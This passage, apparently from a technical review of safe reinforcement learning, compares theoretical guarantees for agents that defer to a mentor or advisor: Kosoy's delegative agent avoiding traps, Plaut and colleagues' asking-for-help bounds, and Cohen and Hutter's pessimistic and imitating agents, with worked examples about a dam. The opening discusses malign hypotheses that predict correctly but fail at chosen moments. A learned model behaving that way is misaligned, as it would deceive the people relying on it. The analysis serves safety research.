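Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for a mentor who behaves deterministically. He expected something like (ε/δ)² questions for a mentor who behaves randomly, because a malign hypothesis could then shift the probabilities slightly at many steps. He thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Practical learning systems probably run one hypothesis most of the time, and running many could multiply the computation they need by the same ratio. He also questioned whether waiting for an answer is always safe, since many systems might stop and wait at the same time.

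Cohen accepted that Christiano's case rules out a logarithmic bound in general, but he considered the case implausible in practice. He argued that if the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the truth will have predicted something else, so early evidence removes wrong hypotheses quickly. The remaining competitors to the truth are hypotheses that could predict correctly but fail at selected moments. He expected many of these to fail at the same moments, so that one answer would remove a large share of them.

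### Avoiding traps one action at a time

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning directly applies the rule for joining safe actions. Her agent must avoid traps, delegating to its advisor when necessary. A trap is a state that rules out good long-run performance whatever the agent does later.

Suppose action A earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action B leads to a state where the reward is zero forever. In a second environment, the effects of A and B are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't safely find out by experiment, because whichever action it tries first is harmless in one environment and permanently ends its reward in the other. It can learn which action is safe by seeing a trustworthy advisor act once.

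If the advisor is sane and the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, every action preserves the best long-run value still attainable. Kosoy calculates that value in the limit where the agent is perfectly patient (the discount factor γ approaches one), so temporary losses don't affect it.

The best attainable value can still change with luck. If it is 0.80 today, tomorrow it might be 0.90 after dry weather or 0.70 after wet weather, with equal probability. The average remains 0.80 after any number of safe actions, so the value is a martingale. A chain of safe actions can end badly, but the agent's choices haven't made that more likely.

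This property alone doesn't guarantee any reward, since an agent could keep a good outcome attainable forever and never pursue it. Kosoy's agent therefore works in intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis according to the current weights and follows the best policy for that hypothesis, delegating whenever it isn't sure that the next action is safe. Each delegation yields, in expectation, at least a minimum amount of information about which hypothesis is true, which limits how many delegations the agent needs.

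The agent also discards hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold η, because otherwise one very unlikely hypothesis could make it delegate indefinitely. This creates a small risk of discarding the true hypothesis, which is the only way the agent could enter a trap. With N hypotheses, the risk is at most η(N − 1), so with ten hypotheses and η = 0.001 it is at most 0.9 percent.

When the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows 10,000-fold, the bound on the agent's average shortfall from the best policy falls tenfold, and the bound on delegations grows only tenfold. The bounds are still large for realistic horizons. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and twenty actions, the advisor takes an optimal action at least 1 percent of the time, and a mistake that isn't a trap loses the agent about ten steps of reward. If the unspecified constant in Kosoy's formula is 1, the horizon must be about 30 trillion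 steps for the shortfall bound to fall to 10 percent of the maximum reward.

The agent can do much better than its advisor. An advisor who takes the best action 1 percent of the time has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of doing so ten times in a row, while an agent that has learned which action is best can do so every time. Here, combining familiar actions into an unfamiliar sequence is both safe and useful. But this depends on the advisor being safe in every state, the state including all relevant information, and the finite list of hypotheses including the true one.

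### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut and colleagues allow an infinite variety of situations and don't use a list of hypotheses about the world. Their objective is the product of each round's chance of avoiding catastrophe, which makes it easy to combine bounds on single rounds into a bound on the whole sequence. For numbers between 0 and 1, the difference between two products is at most the sum of the differences between their corresponding factors. The agent's total risk therefore exceeds the mentor's by at most the number of rounds in which their actions differ, multiplied by the largest risk that any one of those differing actions can add.

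To limit the harm from a mistake, Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that advice carries over to similar situations. Each situation is a point in a space of n features, such as water level and gate positions. If the mentor's action in one situation is used in another at distance D, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the chance with the correct action by at most L × D, where L is a fixed number.

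The agent keeps a weighted set of candidate policies for the mentor and updates it when he answers a question. It sometimes asks him at random to check the candidates, and it also asks when he hasn't taken the proposed action in any sufficiently similar situation. Suppose L is 0.05 and the agent acts alone only within a distance of 0.001 of a situation where the mentor took the same action. Each mistake then adds at most 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 to the risk, so 200 mistakes add at most 1 percentage point.

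At the reservoir, the operator may have closed the outlet at almost the same water level but with the spillway open. If the features include the spillway's position and weight it heavily enough, that example is far from the present situation, and the agent asks before closing the outlet. If the features include only the water level, the operator no longer fits the model, because his choices also depend on the spillway. Sharp boundaries are also a problem, because where a few centimeters of water decide whether the reservoir can hold a storm's water, L has to be large, and the bound on risk grows in proportion to L.

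Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without a further restriction on the mentor, an agent facing some problems must either keep asking at a constant rate or almost certainly cause catastrophe. Their proof divides the situations into many small sections, in each of which one of two actions is right, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the others.

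With 10,000 sections, L = 1 and a million rounds, each wrong action adds an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks in a tenth of the sections and guesses in the rest makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is about 1 in 77,000, compared with 100 percent for the mentor.

The positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn under the ordinary theory, which assumes that no mistake is fatal. Both the total extra risk and the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor a question then go to zero as the number of rounds grows. How quickly they fall depends strongly on the number of features. For a million rounds, the bounds give the following values when constants and logarithms are left out.

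| Features | Extra risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 370,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

With ten features, the agent might ask in most rounds and still have only a weak guarantee. The bounds describe the worst case, so an agent in a regular environment may do better.

Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent can keep both its total reward shortfall and the number of times it asks for help growing more slowly than time in environments that its actions can permanently change. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* shows that it can, again under standard learning assumptions and when knowledge carries over between similar states.

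Limiting this kind of shortfall also limits disasters, because the shortfall is measured against a mentor who follows his own course from the start. If the agent had a 5 percent chance of losing the dam in its first year, and losing it halved the reward on every later day, the expected shortfall would then grow by 0.025 of a day's reward each day. The result rules out such growth in proportion to time. The limit provides less protection against a disaster near the end of the period, which would reduce the reward on only a few days.

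### Surpassing the mentor

The guarantees differ in what they bound, what they require of the mentor, and whether they leave room to improve on him.

| Design | What it bounds | What the mentor must be like | Can the agent surpass him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Chance that the agent's own action first causes a given event | Anyone, but he may cause the event himself | Yes |
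| Cautious imitator (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda) | Chance of any event that is unlikely when he acts throughout | Safe on his own course; his policy is among the models | Hardly |
| KL limit to the cautious imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | Divergence from him over the whole future | The same | Within the limit |
| Delegation (Kosoy) | Shortfall from the best policy | Safe in every state and sometimes optimal | Yes, up to the best policy |
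| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | Extra risk in the situations the agent meets | Nearly always safe there; his policy is learnable | No guarantee |
| Asking for help, irreversible changes (*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*) | Shortfall from his own course | Good on his own course; his advice carries over | No guarantee |

Cohen and Hutter say the mentor in their design sets a lower limit on the agent's ability, while pessimism provides the safety. In the other designs, most of the safety comes from the mentor. They use this difference to argue informally that a pessimist can outperform an imitator. The pessimist may follow any plan that looks good in every world-model it takes seriously, even if the mentor would never think of it, whereas an imitator that discovers a better plan has no reason to use it.

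The coin-flipping mentor earns 0.75 per flip on average, and so does an imitator that has learned his policy. A KL limit of 10 nats over 1,000 flips lets an agent get about 570 heads and earn 0.785 per flip. Over a million flips, the same limit allows only about 2,200 extra heads, and the average falls to 0.751. Kosoy's agent can learn to choose heads almost every time, because both actions are safe and the mentor often takes the better one. For the pessimist with γ = 0.9, the margin in Cohen and Hutter's proof guarantees only about 0.755 in the long run, so they support a larger advantage mainly with informal argument.

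A limit on unlikely runs applies to good runs as well as bad ones. Twenty excellent decisions in a row may be as improbable under the mentor as twenty steps toward a flood, and the cautious imitator keeps both improbable. Kosoy's agent can produce the excellent run because the assumption that her advisor is safe in every state already rules out the flood. Without that assumption, a design that restricts runs only by their probability under the mentor can't allow the excellent run while preventing the flood.

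Some useful work may also require a step that no mentor would take. Suppose an exceptional storm will destroy the dam unless the operator fully opens the spillway and the outlet at the same time, which the operator would never do. The cautious imitator won't do it either, and an agent under the KL limit can't, because the divergence would be infinite. Kosoy's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires that in every state the advisor sometimes takes the best action. Plaut and colleagues' agent has no shortfall if it loses the dam exactly as the operator would have. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation in their proposal, which they present as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" rather than to the best possible performance.

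The pessimist could open both sets of gates without a demonstration only if β were so low that the pessimist would also fail to block a dangerous closure of equal weight.
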